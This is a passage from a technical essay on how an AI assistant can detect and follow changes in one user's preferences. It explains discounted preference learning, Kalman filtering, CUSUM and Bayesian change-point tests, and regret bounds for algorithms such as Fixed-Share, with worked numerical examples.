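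- For abrupt change, one automatic judge labelled the comparisons before step 51, 66 or 81, and a different judge labelled the rest. With a change at step 81, only 20% of the data reflect the new preference, but a γ of 0.95 gives them about 65% of the weight. When the judges disagreed on most pairs and the change came late, the discounted method led by as much as 20 percentage points. When they disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, ordinary DPO did about as well.
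- A third dataset switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. Discounting won again, by over 10 points when the switch was gradual. In the runs with an abrupt switch, however, the researchers set γ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which a real assistant wouldn't know.

When there was no drift, discounting older comparisons did no measurable harm. That is encouraging, but these datasets had 10,000 to 15,000 comparisons, and an assistant might get only a few hundred from one person. With so few, losing evidence should do more harm. All the drift was also artificial, and in most cases it was created by replacing one judge or population with another.

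### Later methods

Non-stationary DPO trains once, on a complete record, with a single rate of forgetting. Some later methods change either the one-time training or the single rate. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) updates after every round, for a class of models that includes logistic ones. Its memory and computation per round stay constant as the history grows, which an assistant that runs for years would need. If the total amount of change is held fixed, its bounds on dynamic regret over T rounds grow as T^(3/4) under gradual drift and T^(2/3) under occasional abrupt changes, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks over time.

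*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) describes a method that forgets faster when the user's latest message closely matches an earlier one. The idea is that a correction usually resembles what it corrects, as "I don't love X" resembles "I love X". Repeating a preference would also produce a close match, so the method may forget faster even when the preference hasn't changed.

Liao's main example is a user who said ten turns ago that they love spicy food and now reports a stomach ache. The assistant should stop suggesting curry today, but the stomach ache is a change of context, and the user will presumably still love spicy food next week. An assistant that responded by forgetting the preference would have to learn it again.

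### What uniform forgetting destroys

Windows and discounts usually give all evidence of the same age the same weight, regardless of which preference it concerns. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) consider a user who cares about length and formality, and whose preference about length reverses. Uniform forgetting also discards what the system knew about formality. They show that if a model is about equally sure of d features and only s of them have changed, discounting everything creates d/s times as much uncertainty as discounting only those s. Their system has 128 features, and they estimate that about five are affected, so the ratio is roughly 25.

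That ratio measures uncertainty, not mistakes. Each new message still carries some evidence about formality, so the assistant doesn't have to start again, but its estimate stays less precise than it could be. If the preference for formality never changes and r = 1, a plain average of 1,000 answers has a squared error of 0.001. With a gain of 0.095, the learner's squared error stays at 0.05 however many more answers it gets.

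Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also ran an experiment on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, in which they reversed every rating from half the users. At each step, a learner picked one of four replies and saw the user's rating of it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking at random got an average rating of 0.542. Learners with sliding windows averaged between 0.544 and 0.560, and a simple learner that always picked the reply with the highest predicted rating averaged 0.601. Their own method, which forgets only where its predictions fail, averaged 0.641 after ten passes over the same data, but after one pass it was level with the simple learner.

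The poor result for windows is weak evidence about how they would work for an assistant with one user. The windows held 200 to 1,000 interactions from about 1,500 people, so even the longest averaged less than one per person. Each affected user's ratings also reversed completely, so the experiment didn't test partial changes, such as a user changing her mind about length but not formality.

Giving recent evidence more weight works worst for preferences that rarely come up. Suppose the person writes a letter of condolence about once every 300 tasks and has firm views on how it should read. With γ = 0.99, her last correction has 5% of its original weight when the next letter is due, and a window of 200 tasks no longer contains it. *Ballad* (2026), which uses a sliding window to choose among language models, describes a related problem in which the system has to retry any option it hasn't used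 within the window. For a personal assistant, this would mean occasionally sending the person a kind of draft she dislikes to check whether she still dislikes it.

A Kalman filter that tracks the condolence letters separately avoids the worst of this. When no letters come up, its estimate stays the same while its variance grows by q per task. After 300 tasks without a letter at q = 0.01, the variance has grown by 3, so with r = 1 the next correction will have a gain of at least 0.75. Until then, the assistant can still use the old estimate.

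*SPRInG* divided the research abstracts of 100 people and the product reviews of another 100 into five consecutive periods, and scored models by how many words their drafts shared with what the person actually wrote. For abstracts, a personal add-on trained only on the current period averaged 0.319. The same kind of add-on trained on everything so far averaged 0.300, and fell from 0.319 to 0.282 over the last four periods. For reviews, the averages were 0.307 and 0.309. Older data lowered scores only for abstracts, perhaps because researchers move on to new topics, which need not involve any change in preference.

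A third method, which mixed selected old examples with the new ones, beat both, scoring 0.337 on abstracts and 0.312 on reviews. The methods differ in other ways too, but this suggests that the old examples were still useful. *SPRInG* itself stores up to 50 past examples per user, choosing those that the updated model still predicts badly, because training tends to miss rare but important details.

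Developers can also exempt some information from forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes the general problem as deciding which values to preserve, which to update, and which to apply only in certain contexts. Liao decides part of this in advance by exempting the developer's instructions and safety guidelines at the start of a conversation and letting everything after them fade. If a user asked once, in the middle of a conversation, that the assistant never mention her illness to clients, her request would fade too.

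## Telling a lasting change from a noisy answer

The Kalman filter requires values for how fast the preference moves (q) and how noisy the answers are (r). A single surprising answer is little help in estimating either, because drift and noise both produce surprises. But the assistant can estimate them by comparing pairs of answers given close together in time with pairs given far apart.

### Comparing answers across short and long gaps

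Suppose the person rates the same kind of draft at task t and again k tasks later. Each rating has its own random error, and together the two errors add 2r to the expected squared difference. In between, the preference has taken k random steps, which add kq:

E[(y_(t+k) − y_t)²] = 2r + kq

With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the expected squared difference is 2.01 for neighbouring tasks and 3 for tasks 100 apart. An assistant that observed these two values could recover q by dividing the increase of 0.99 by the 99 extra tasks, which gives 0.01. The remaining 2 of the 2.01 for neighbouring tasks must be noise.

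Squared differences vary a lot, so it takes a little over 100 independent pairs at each gap for the difference between 2.01 and 3 to reach two standard errors. Pairs from one person's history overlap, so an assistant would need more.

*A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* describes the same clue in terms of autocorrelation, the degree to which one answer resembles the next. Drift and noise both make answers more variable, but drift raises the autocorrelation and noise lowers it. A learner that ignores one will mistake it for the other. In the simulations of *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, a learner that did not account for noise learned faster as the answers became noisier, when it should have learned more slowly.

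The method also works for choices. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* uses a "true and error" model, which assumes that errors are independent and that preferences don't change over short periods. If someone contradicts herself within such a period, at least one of the choices must be an error. Someone who picks her preferred draft 88% of the time will contradict herself on 21% of immediate repeats, but on 79% of repeats if her preference has reversed between the two choices.

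*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to differences between people, using 74,264 correlations between earlier and later measurements of their appetite for risk. Random error lowers these correlations at every gap, while real change lowers them more as the gap grows, so a model can estimate the two separately. When people described their own willingness to take risks, about 61% of the variation between them came from something other than random error. For behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, the figure was 25%. A low figure can also mean that people differ little on a task, so it doesn't translate directly into r for one person. Still, it is a reason not to assume that choices are more reliable than what people say about themselves.

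### When the comparison misleads

The formula assumes that each answer has an independent error. But someone who answers the same question twice within a minute may repeat her first answer from memory, which leads the assistant to underestimate the noise. Over longer gaps, her memory fades and her answers vary more, and the assistant mistakes the added variation for drift.

*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) measured how much remembering earlier ratings distorts the variance of repeated ones. In one experiment, 50 people rated the beauty of 75 images, each paired with a name. They later rated each image again, once while looking at it and once from its name alone, to test how well they remembered their ratings. Across the experiments, memory seriously distorted the measured variance when people repeatedly rated a single item, but the distortion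 was only about 10% when the set had nine or more items. An assistant that spreads repeated questions among other tasks should therefore avoid most of this distortion. It can't wait indefinitely to repeat a question, though, because a longer interval reduces recall but gives the thing being measured more time to change, as *Test–retest stability of patient experience items* notes.

Moods cause a different problem by making the errors in neighbouring answers similar. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people each made 210 choices between snacks. Sixty pairs of snacks appeared twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two presentations were close together. By the gap test, their preferences drifted within a single session.

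To check this, the researchers used an algorithm that raises the value of a snack each time someone chooses it and lowers the value of the rejected one. The algorithm explained the choices better when it went through them in the order they were made than in reverse. If the values were fixed, the order shouldn't matter. The result held in one other dataset but not in a third. The check guards against an artefact described in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Someone who liked A more than B all along may rate them equally at first because the ratings are noisy, then choose A and later rate it higher, which can look as if the choice changed their preference.

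So the values probably did move, but the change may not last. Zylberberg and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which people work out the value of a snack afresh each time, and successive impressions of the same snack are correlated. They suggest that a slowly changing state of mind could be responsible. For example, a person who craves salt will choose salty snacks for a while and then stop.

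Comparing answers separated by longer gaps can distinguish a mood from drift. Suppose there is no drift, but the noise includes a mood with a variance of 0.5, whose correlation with its earlier value falls by 10% with each task. The expected squared difference is 2.1 at a gap of 1 and 3.0 at a gap of 100, almost the same as in the drift example. At a gap of 200 it is still 3.0, whereas drift would have raised it to 4. Comparing answers from the same time on different days can control for fatigue within a working day. Fatigue or boredom that builds up over weeks would be much harder to separate from drift.

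Even with perfect data, the gap test can't distinguish gradual drift from sudden jumps. If the preference jumps by 2 points in a random direction about once every 400 tasks, the expected squared difference grows by 0.01 per task, just as it does with tiny steps at every task. Detecting a jump soon after it happens requires another method.

### The CUSUM test

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose the person corrects 10% of the assistant's drafts while her preference is stable and would correct 50% after it changes. The test has four steps.

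1. Start a running sum at 0.
2. After each task, add the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is after a change than before it. A correction is five times as likely (50% against 10%), so it adds ln 5, or 1.61. An acceptance is 1.8 times less likely (50% against 90%), so it subtracts ln 1.8, or 0.59.
3. If the sum falls below 0, reset it to 0. Otherwise, a long run of acceptances would count against a change that happened afterwards.
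4. If the sum reaches a threshold h, conclude that the preference has changed. The most likely date is just after the sum was last at 0.

The sum is S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Z_t), where Z_t is the amount from step 2. It measures the evidence for a change at whichever past date fits best, according to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the test to the reasoning of language models.

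While the preference is stable, the sum falls by 0.37 per task on average and keeps returning to 0. After the change, it rises by 0.51 per task on average. With a threshold h of ln 1000, or 6.91, detection therefore takes about 14 tasks (6.91/0.51). The sum usually overshoots the threshold a little, which adds to the delay, but a bound by the statistician Gary Lorden, set out in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), implies that the average delay can't exceed 18.5 tasks. False alarms are on average at least e^h tasks apart, or 1,000 here, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). The true average in this example is several thousand.

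A lower threshold speeds up detection but makes it easier for chance to trigger an alarm. At a threshold of ln 100, detection takes about 9 tasks, but three corrections in a row are enough to trigger an alarm, and someone who corrects 10% of drafts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of correcting any given three in a row. At ln 1000, the shortest run that triggers an alarm is five corrections, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Longer runs that include a few acceptances can also trigger an alarm at either threshold. Each tenfold increase in the guaranteed time between false alarms adds about 4.5 tasks to the detection delay.

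No test avoids the trade-off between false alarms and delay. If the assistant knows the correction rates before and after the change, CUSUM has the smallest delay possible for a given limit on false alarms, as *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) notes. Delay is usually measured as the worst-case average, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines over every possible date of the change and every possible record before it. The trade-off gets worse when the assistant monitors many preferences. If it runs 50 separate tests, each guaranteed only 1,000 tasks between false alarms on average, it could face a false alarm every 20 tasks.

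Small changes are much harder to detect. If the correction rate rises from 10% to only 20%, a test designed for that change needs roughly 140 tasks at the same threshold. A test designed for a rise to 50% does even worse, because its sum rises on average only if the person corrects more than about 27% of drafts. At a true rate of 20%, the sum falls by an average of 0.15 per task and reaches the threshold only by chance.

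An assistant won't usually know the new rate in advance. The generalized likelihood ratio test estimates it from the data, but takes longer to detect a change. It also takes more computation because it lacks CUSUM's simple running sum. In the simulations in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (2025), estimating the old rate as well added more delay than estimating the new one. An assistant with a long record should know the old rate well, which should reduce that added delay.

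Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report a much shorter delay for *PEARL*, which keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. After each interaction, the latest error gets 70% weight and the previous average 30%. They prove that the average reaches at least half of its new level within one interaction of a change. But a single careless rating raises the average just as quickly, so the average doesn't show whether a change will last. *PEARL* tolerates this because it responds mildly to a surprise. It becomes less certain about the features involved and explores a little more, which happens in about 40% of interactions.

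### Bayesian change-point detection

CUSUM gives no result until the sum reaches the threshold. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an alternative that keeps a probability for every possible time since the last change, called the run length. For each run length, it also keeps a summary of the answers since that change, such as the number of corrections and acceptances. When a new answer arrives, the algorithm updates the probabilities and summaries as follows.

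1. For each run length, it calculates how likely the new answer was, using only the answers from that run.
2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by that likelihood and by the chance that the run continues, 1 − H. The run is now one task longer.
3. It adds up the probability that each run has just ended, using H in place of 1 − H, and assigns the total to a run length of 0.
4. It rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and adds the new answer to each summary.

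H is the hazard, the chance of a change at any given task. If changes come on average every 200 tasks and are equally likely at every task, H is 1/200. The algorithm predicts the next answer by averaging the predictions for all possible run lengths, weighting each prediction by the probability of its run length.

Suppose the person has corrected 10 of the last 100 drafts, and the assistant is sure that nothing changed during that time. It has no idea what her correction rate would be after a change, so it treats every rate as equally likely. Then she corrects several drafts in a row:

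| Corrections in a row | CUSUM sum (threshold 6.91) | Probability that her preference changed when the streak began or during it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 13% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 48% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 85% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 97% |

After three corrections from the user, the assistant should consider a lasting change in her preference about as likely as not, and it could offer both a short and a full draft. If she then accepted two short drafts unedited, the probability of a change would fall back to about 9%. The assistant never has to make a final decision about whether to discard its old evidence.

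The exact method adds one possible run length after every task, so each update takes more computation as the record grows. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their combined probability is below a small limit such as 0.0001, which keeps the average computation per task constant. They tested the method on measurements from a well, stock returns and the dates of mining disasters. The drops in run length matched the abrupt changes in the well data, but none of these datasets involves a person's preferences.

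The method assumes that the situation after a change is unrelated to the one before it, which fits people badly. Applied to all of a person's preferences together, it would have the same drawback as uniform forgetting, so the assistant should keep separate run lengths for separate preferences. It would also have to relearn an old preference if the person returned to it, unless it kept a memory of earlier ones. Because the method assumes that changes are abrupt, it would have to treat gradual drift as a series of small jumps.

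### A new context that looks like a new preference

Both methods also react to a change of context. If the assistant writes everything short for the person who has always wanted full messages for clients, she corrects the client messages and accepts the rest. When client messages go from 10% to 50% of the total, her correction rate also rises from 10% to 50%. CUSUM then raises an alarm after about 14 tasks, just as it would if she had changed her mind. If the assistant reacts by writing full drafts for everyone, half of them will still be wrong.

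An assistant can avoid this false alarm by keeping a separate record for each kind of recipient. If a user corrects every message to clients and no others, the correction rate in each record stays the same when her work changes, so the test raises no alarm. However, the assistant also takes longer to respond to real changes. With ten equally common kinds of recipient, a test that needs 14 answers about one of them has to wait for about 140 tasks.

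In statistics, a nuisance change is one that affects the data but doesn't matter. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) looks for tests that ignore such a change but still quickly detect a critical one, such as a fault in a motor bearing. It evaluates false alarms under the worst possible timing of the nuisance change. The tests need a model of how the nuisance change alters the data. An assistant could estimate how a new mix of recipients affects corrections, but it would struggle to estimate the effect of circumstances it can't observe, such as a deadline or a bad night's sleep.

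*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with several competing objectives whose importance shifts with context. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the objectives' current weights, updates it from recent interaction and acts accordingly. This gives the agent an estimate of current priorities, but an assistant also needs to remember which priorities belong to which circumstances, or it will have to infer them again each time the circumstances return.

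*Tasteply* (2026) lets users of social media feeds separate their stable taste from their situational preferences. Its interface shows stable taste as a field covering the whole space and each situational preference as a point of attraction within it, and users can adjust either directly. The exploratory study had only five participants, so it is hard to know whether most users could or would sort their preferences this way.

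### When to ask

An assistant can often find out faster by asking the person whether her preference has changed. Suppose it asks whether she now wants full drafts, and she answers correctly 95% of the time, whether or not her preference has changed. If it has, her answer adds 2.65 to the CUSUM statistic on average. That is about as much as 5 ordinary tasks add when the correction rate has risen from 10% to 50%, or 60 tasks when it has risen only to 20%.

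Asking the person is therefore most useful when the change is small, even though each wrong draft may matter less. After a rise to 50%, she makes five or six extra corrections before the test detects the change. After a rise to 20%, she makes about 14, because detection takes much longer. Asking also helps with preferences that rarely come up, since passive evidence about letters of condolence, for example, could take years to accumulate. When the change is large and the task is frequent, a few more drafts will probably show whether it is lasting, without interrupting her.

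Asking a user the same question again adds much less information than asking the first time, because she may remember and repeat her answer. The assistant should also choose carefully which preferences to ask about. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) studies how to detect a change when an observer can take only one of several measurements at a time. Its methods balance measurements that already show signs of a change against those the observer has rarely taken. By the same logic, an assistant should mostly ask about preferences where corrections have become more common, and occasionally check one it has little recent evidence about.

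Asking the person is most valuable when the assistant needs to know why a preference changed. Suppose her promotion may have changed her taste, or she may have gotten used to the full drafts the assistant offered by default. If both explanations predict that her corrections of short drafts will rise from 10% to 50%, each choice she makes has the same probability under both. A CUSUM test between them would add ln 1, or 0, after each task, however long it ran. Observing more choices helps only if the explanations predict different choices in some situation, for instance if a habit would fade once the assistant stopped offering full drafts.

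Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and suggest sometimes pointing out people's contradictions to them. But people can also be wrong about how they make decisions. At the end of the kidney study, participants who had completed all five sessions ranked the features by importance and described their strategies, and these accounts didn't always match the models fitted to their choices. If someone says she now wants full drafts because of her promotion, the assistant should treat this as good evidence but keep checking it against her later corrections.

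## Guarantees for following a moving preference

The Kalman filter, CUSUM and Bayesian change-point detection all depend on a model of how preferences move or how answers vary, and they do worse when the model is wrong. Regret theory needs no such model. Its guarantees hold for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, whether the person's preferences drift, jump or go back and forth. But they ensure only that the assistant will do nearly as well as some competitor, so they are of little use if that competitor does badly.

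### Measures for a changing competitor

Static regret compares the assistant with one fixed choice. Dynamic regret lets the competitor make a different choice u_t at every task:

Dynamic regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t)

A dynamic regret theorem usually holds for every possible sequence of u_t, with a bound that grows as the sequence changes more. Wang and colleagues warn that comparing only against the choice with the lowest loss at each task can encourage overfitting. For example, if someone always prefers short drafts but picks them 88% of the time, this sequence of choices follows every mistaken pick and switches on about 21% of tasks.

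Tracking regret avoids this by allowing the competitor at most S switches:

Tracking regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min over sequences u with at most S switches of Σ ℓ_t(u_t)

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses the same measure for games in which a human and an assistant share one reward. Adaptive regret returns to a fixed competitor, but takes the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of tasks, from r to s:

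Adaptive regret = max over r ≤ s of [Σ_(t=r..s) ℓ_t(x_t) − min over u of Σ_(t=r..s) ℓ_t(u)]

Strongly adaptive regret is the same maximum over stretches of one length, τ:

Strongly adaptive regret(τ) = max over r of [Σ_(t=r..r+τ−1) ℓ_t(x_t) − min over u of Σ_(t=r..r+τ−1) ℓ_t(u)]

Suppose a person wants short drafts for 500 tasks and full drafts for the next 500, and each draft of the wrong kind counts as one mistake. One assistant always writes short drafts, while another starts the same way but switches to full drafts after 10 mistakes.

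| Measure | Always writes short drafts | Switches after 10 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Static regret | 0 | −490 |
| Tracking regret (one switch) | 500 | 10 |
| Adaptive regret | 500 | 10 |
| Strongly adaptive regret, 100 tasks | 100 | 10 |
| Strongly adaptive regret, 10 tasks | 10 | 10 |

Static regret again does not reflect the first assistant's failure, because either fixed choice would also lose 500. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) gives a similar two-phase example and notes that standard regret-minimizing algorithms fail to adapt in such cases.

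### Fixed-Share

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced Fixed-Share, the standard algorithm for low tracking regret. Suppose the assistant chooses among N options, such as ten styles of draft, and gives each a starting weight of 1/N. In the version that *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) analyses, each task has four steps.

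1. Choose an option at random, with a probability equal to its weight.
2. Observe the loss of every option, including those not chosen.
3. Multiply the weight of each option i by e^(−ηℓ_i), where ℓ_i is its loss and η is a learning rate, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Call the result v_i.
4. Return a small share α of the total weight equally to all options, so that the new weight of option i is (1 − α)v_i + α/N.

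Without the last step, an option's weight would depend only on its total past loss. With η = 0.6, after 200 tasks on which the person wanted short drafts, the weight on full drafts would have fallen by a factor of e^120 relative to the weight on short ones. The two weights would be equal again only after another 200 tasks on which the person wanted full drafts, the same delay as for the assistant that counts all feedback equally.

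With a share of α = 0.005 and ten options, no weight can fall below 0.0005. When the preference changes, the ratio of the newly preferred style's weight to the old one's grows by a factor of about 1.8 per task, and the new style has more than half the weight after 11 tasks, however long the old preference lasted. However, the sharing also makes the assistant pick some other style about 1% of the time while the preference is stable.

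In *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) interpret the share as the probability that the best option changes from one task to the next. The share therefore plays the same role as the hazard H in Bayesian change-point detection, but Fixed-Share needs only one weight per option, not a list of run lengths.

The tracking regret of Fixed-Share is at most of order √(T·S·(log T + log N)). With T = 1,000 tasks, N = 10 options and S = 5 switches, this is √(5,000 × 9.21), or about 215, constants aside. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a bound that includes the constants:

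Tracking regret ≤ [ln N + S ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − S) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηT/8

The term S ln(N/α) accounts for the extra loss from raising a new favourite from the minimum weight after each switch. The next term accounts for the extra loss from giving weight away at all the other tasks, and ηT/8 for the extra loss from reacting strongly to each loss. With α = 0.005 and η = 0.6, the total is about 150.

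This is a worst-case bound. If the person always wants exactly one of the ten styles and gives noiseless feedback, the regret with these settings is only about 70. But according to *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019), the order of the bound can't be improved in general.

The guarantee is much stronger if the assistant only has to predict the person's choices. Each option is then a model that assigns a probability to her next choice, and the assistant predicts with the weighted average of these probabilities. Its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what she chose. For this loss, Adamskiy and colleagues state a bound without the ηT/8 term. The bound is about 45 in the same example, which is as much as the assistant would lose by guessing at random between two drafts 65 times.

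### Guarantees for short stretches

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that low tracking regret doesn't always imply low adaptive regret. An assistant with a tracking regret of 150 might have written 150 wrong drafts in a row, perhaps throughout a project where the person wanted a different style.

Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri introduced adaptive regret in 2007, along with an algorithm called Follow the Leading History. Zhang, Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions*, give users' evolving interests as a reason to study this measure. As they describe it, the algorithm starts a new copy of an ordinary learner at every task and combines the copies' predictions, giving more weight to those that have done well. One copy will always have started just after the latest change, so it learns only from evidence gathered since then. A version that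 needs less computation keeps only about log t copies at task t.

For general convex losses (those whose graph never bends downwards), the full version has an adaptive regret of order √(T log T), and the version that uses less computation has one of order √(T log³ T). At T = 1,000, these are about 83 and 574, ignoring constants. Since the loss on each task is at most 1, regret over a stretch can't exceed the number of tasks in it. The first bound is therefore useless for stretches of up to about 83 tasks, and the second for stretches of up to about 574. The bounds are too large for short stretches because the same number must also cover the longest ones. *Dual Adaptivity* (2025) calls this measure weakly adaptive regret to distinguish it from the later version.

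*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) proposed that version, in which the bound depends on the length of the stretch. Its algorithm runs learners on many time scales at once.

1. Divide the tasks into blocks of length 1, and separately into blocks of length 2, 4, 8 and so on. Start a fresh learner at the beginning of each block and drop it at the end.
2. Give each new learner a weight equal to its learning rate η, which is 1 divided by the square root of the block length, or 1/2 if that is smaller.
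3. At each task, pick an active learner at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and follow its suggestion.
4. Multiply each active learner's weight by 1 + η × (the assistant's loss − the learner's loss).

At task 1,000, ten learners are active. The oldest started at task 512, and the newest covers only task 1,000. Learners on short blocks have a high η, so they gain influence within a few tasks if they do well. Learners on long blocks gain influence slowly but have more evidence to learn from.

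The blocks can also be joined to cover any stretch of tasks. For example, tasks 1 to 30 split into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the regret on each block is of order √(block length), the sum is about 14.5, or 2.6 times √30. This ratio stays bounded for longer stretches because the block lengths keep halving towards each end. The regret over any τ tasks is therefore of order √τ log T, which later work reduced to √(τ log T).

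However, the constants are large. For a stretch of τ tasks that ends at task s, the bound of Daniely and colleagues includes the term 40 log(s + 1)√τ, which is larger than τ unless the stretch has more than 200,000 tasks. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for an assistant that serves one person, though the algorithm may do much better in practice.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues offer a more practical guarantee for Fixed-Share. If η and α are tuned for stretches of up to τ tasks, the regret on every such stretch is at most √((τ/2) ln(eNτ)). With ten options, this bound is 20 for stretches of up to 100 tasks and 10 for stretches of up to 30. But this tuning gives a weaker guarantee for someone whose preferences are stable. When tuned for 30-task stretches, Fixed-Share has a regret bound of about 190 over 1,000 tasks with a fixed preference, compared with 34 for a learner tuned for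 that case.

### From stretches to the whole record

A guarantee for every stretch implies one for the whole record. A competitor with S switches makes the same choice throughout each of S + 1 stretches, whose lengths τ_1, τ_2 and so on add up to T. If the learner's regret on each stretch is at most C√τ_i, its tracking regret is at most

C√τ_1 + … + C√τ_(S+1) ≤ C√((S + 1)T)

because a sum of square roots with a fixed total is largest when all the lengths are equal. With 1,000 tasks and five switches, six equal stretches give about 77C. If two stretches have 500 and 300 tasks and the other four have 50 each, the sum is 68C. The learner doesn't need to know when the switches happen or how many there are.

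The bound is much weaker if the learner has only a single adaptive regret bound R for stretches of every length. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) note in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* that the tracking regret with S switches is then at most (S + 1)R. With R = 83 and five switches, this is about 500, half the maximum possible loss.

### Gradual drift

Counting switches works badly for gradual drift, since a preference that moves slightly at every task switches T − 1 times. Total variation measures how far the losses move instead:

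V_T = Σ_(t=2..T) max over x of |ℓ_t(x) − ℓ_(t−1)(x)|

A simple way to take advantage of a small V_T is to restart an ordinary learner every τ tasks. Within each block, its static regret is of order √τ. The best fixed choice for a block also loses something compared with the best choice at each task, but at most 2τ times the variation within the block. Over all T/τ blocks, the dynamic regret is therefore of order

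T/√τ + 2τV_T

Short blocks increase the first term because the learner restarts more often, and long blocks increase the second because the learner relies on older evidence. The best length is about (T/V_T)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2020) credits this result to Besbes and colleagues. Ignoring constants, the regret at T = 1,000 is 100 if V_T is 1 and 215 if V_T is 10.

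If the losses move by a steady amount v per task, V_T is about vT and the bound becomes v^(1/3) T. The guaranteed average regret per task is then the same however long the assistant serves the person. At v = 0.01 it is about 0.22, and the drift would have to be eight times slower to halve it.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of tasks T, if preferences can change without limit. Suppose a person flips a coin before each task to decide whether she wants a short or a full draft. Any assistant will be wrong about half the time, while a competitor that can change at every task is never wrong. The dynamic regret is therefore about T/2, and more data doesn't help because past choices don't predict the next one.

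When the options lie on a scale, such as message length, theorists often measure drift by the path length P_T, the total distance that the competitor's choices move. For convex losses, the best achievable order of regret is √((1 + P_T)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. If draft length runs from 0 to 1 and the preferred length moves a total of P_T = 10 over T = 1,000 tasks, this gives about 105. For squared error, the order improves to 1 + P_T^(2/3) T^(1/3), or about 47 in the same example.

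### When the rate of change is unknown

The right settings for Fixed-Share depend on S, which nobody knows in advance. If the settings are chosen for five switches but the person switches 50 times, the bound rises to about 720, compared with about 400 under the right settings. Orabona similarly calls it unreasonable to assume that the learner knows the exact path length.

One remedy is to lower the share over time. Adamskiy and colleagues show that for the logarithmic loss, Follow the Leading History makes the same predictions as Fixed-Share with a share that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This version can be run without knowing S or T, and its regret on any stretch that ends at task s is at most ln N + ln s. For six stretches in 1,000 tasks, the total is at most 55, compared with 45 when S is known, so for this loss, not knowing S adds little regret. In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line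 Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet instead tunes the share from the data, which adds about as much loss as learning the bias of a coin, but the memory this requires grows with T.

For other losses, the usual solution is to run several learners in parallel. ADER, an algorithm in Orabona's textbook, combines learners with different learning rates and comes within logarithmic factors of the best bound for every path length. Zhang, Lu and Yang combine learners on blocks of many lengths, as Daniely and colleagues do, but they start each new learner from the last decision of the previous learner with the same block length. This change gives low dynamic regret as well as low adaptive regret.

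Wang and colleagues have shown that an algorithm with optimal adaptive regret on all stretches does not always have optimal dynamic regret, contrary to what some theorists had expected. In their examples, the dynamic regret is of order P_T^(2/5) T^(3/5), when the best possible is P_T^(1/2) T^(1/2). The adaptive regret guarantee covers only fixed choices, but a competitor can keep moving. Fixed choices on short stretches approximate the competitor's movement well, but the regret from many short stretches adds up.

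The implication holds for an assistant that chooses from a finite list of styles. For continuous options, Wang and colleagues restore it by running the learner with modified losses on a larger set of options, then converting its decisions back to the original set.

*A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret* (2026) gives bounds that partly replace T with how much the losses' slopes change. These bounds are much smaller if the losses hardly change from one task to the next, though noisy feedback would probably remove much of that advantage.

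### Returning to an earlier preference

People sometimes go back to an old preference, as when someone alternates between a formal and an informal style. Fixed-Share learns an old preference no faster than a new one, because it divides the weight it redistributes equally among all options. In 2002, Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth modified it to redistribute part of the weight according to each option's past weights, so a former favourite recovers faster than an option that was never any good.

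Suppose the assistant has 100 styles, and the person switches 20 times in 1,000 tasks but only between two of them. Herbster and Warmuth's bound for the logarithmic loss is of order S log N + S log(T/S), which comes to 170. For a competitor that uses only m different options, it falls to

m log(N/m) + S log m + S log(T/S)

or about 100. The assistant has to identify the two styles only once. After that, each switch requires it only to choose between them and notice that a switch has happened.

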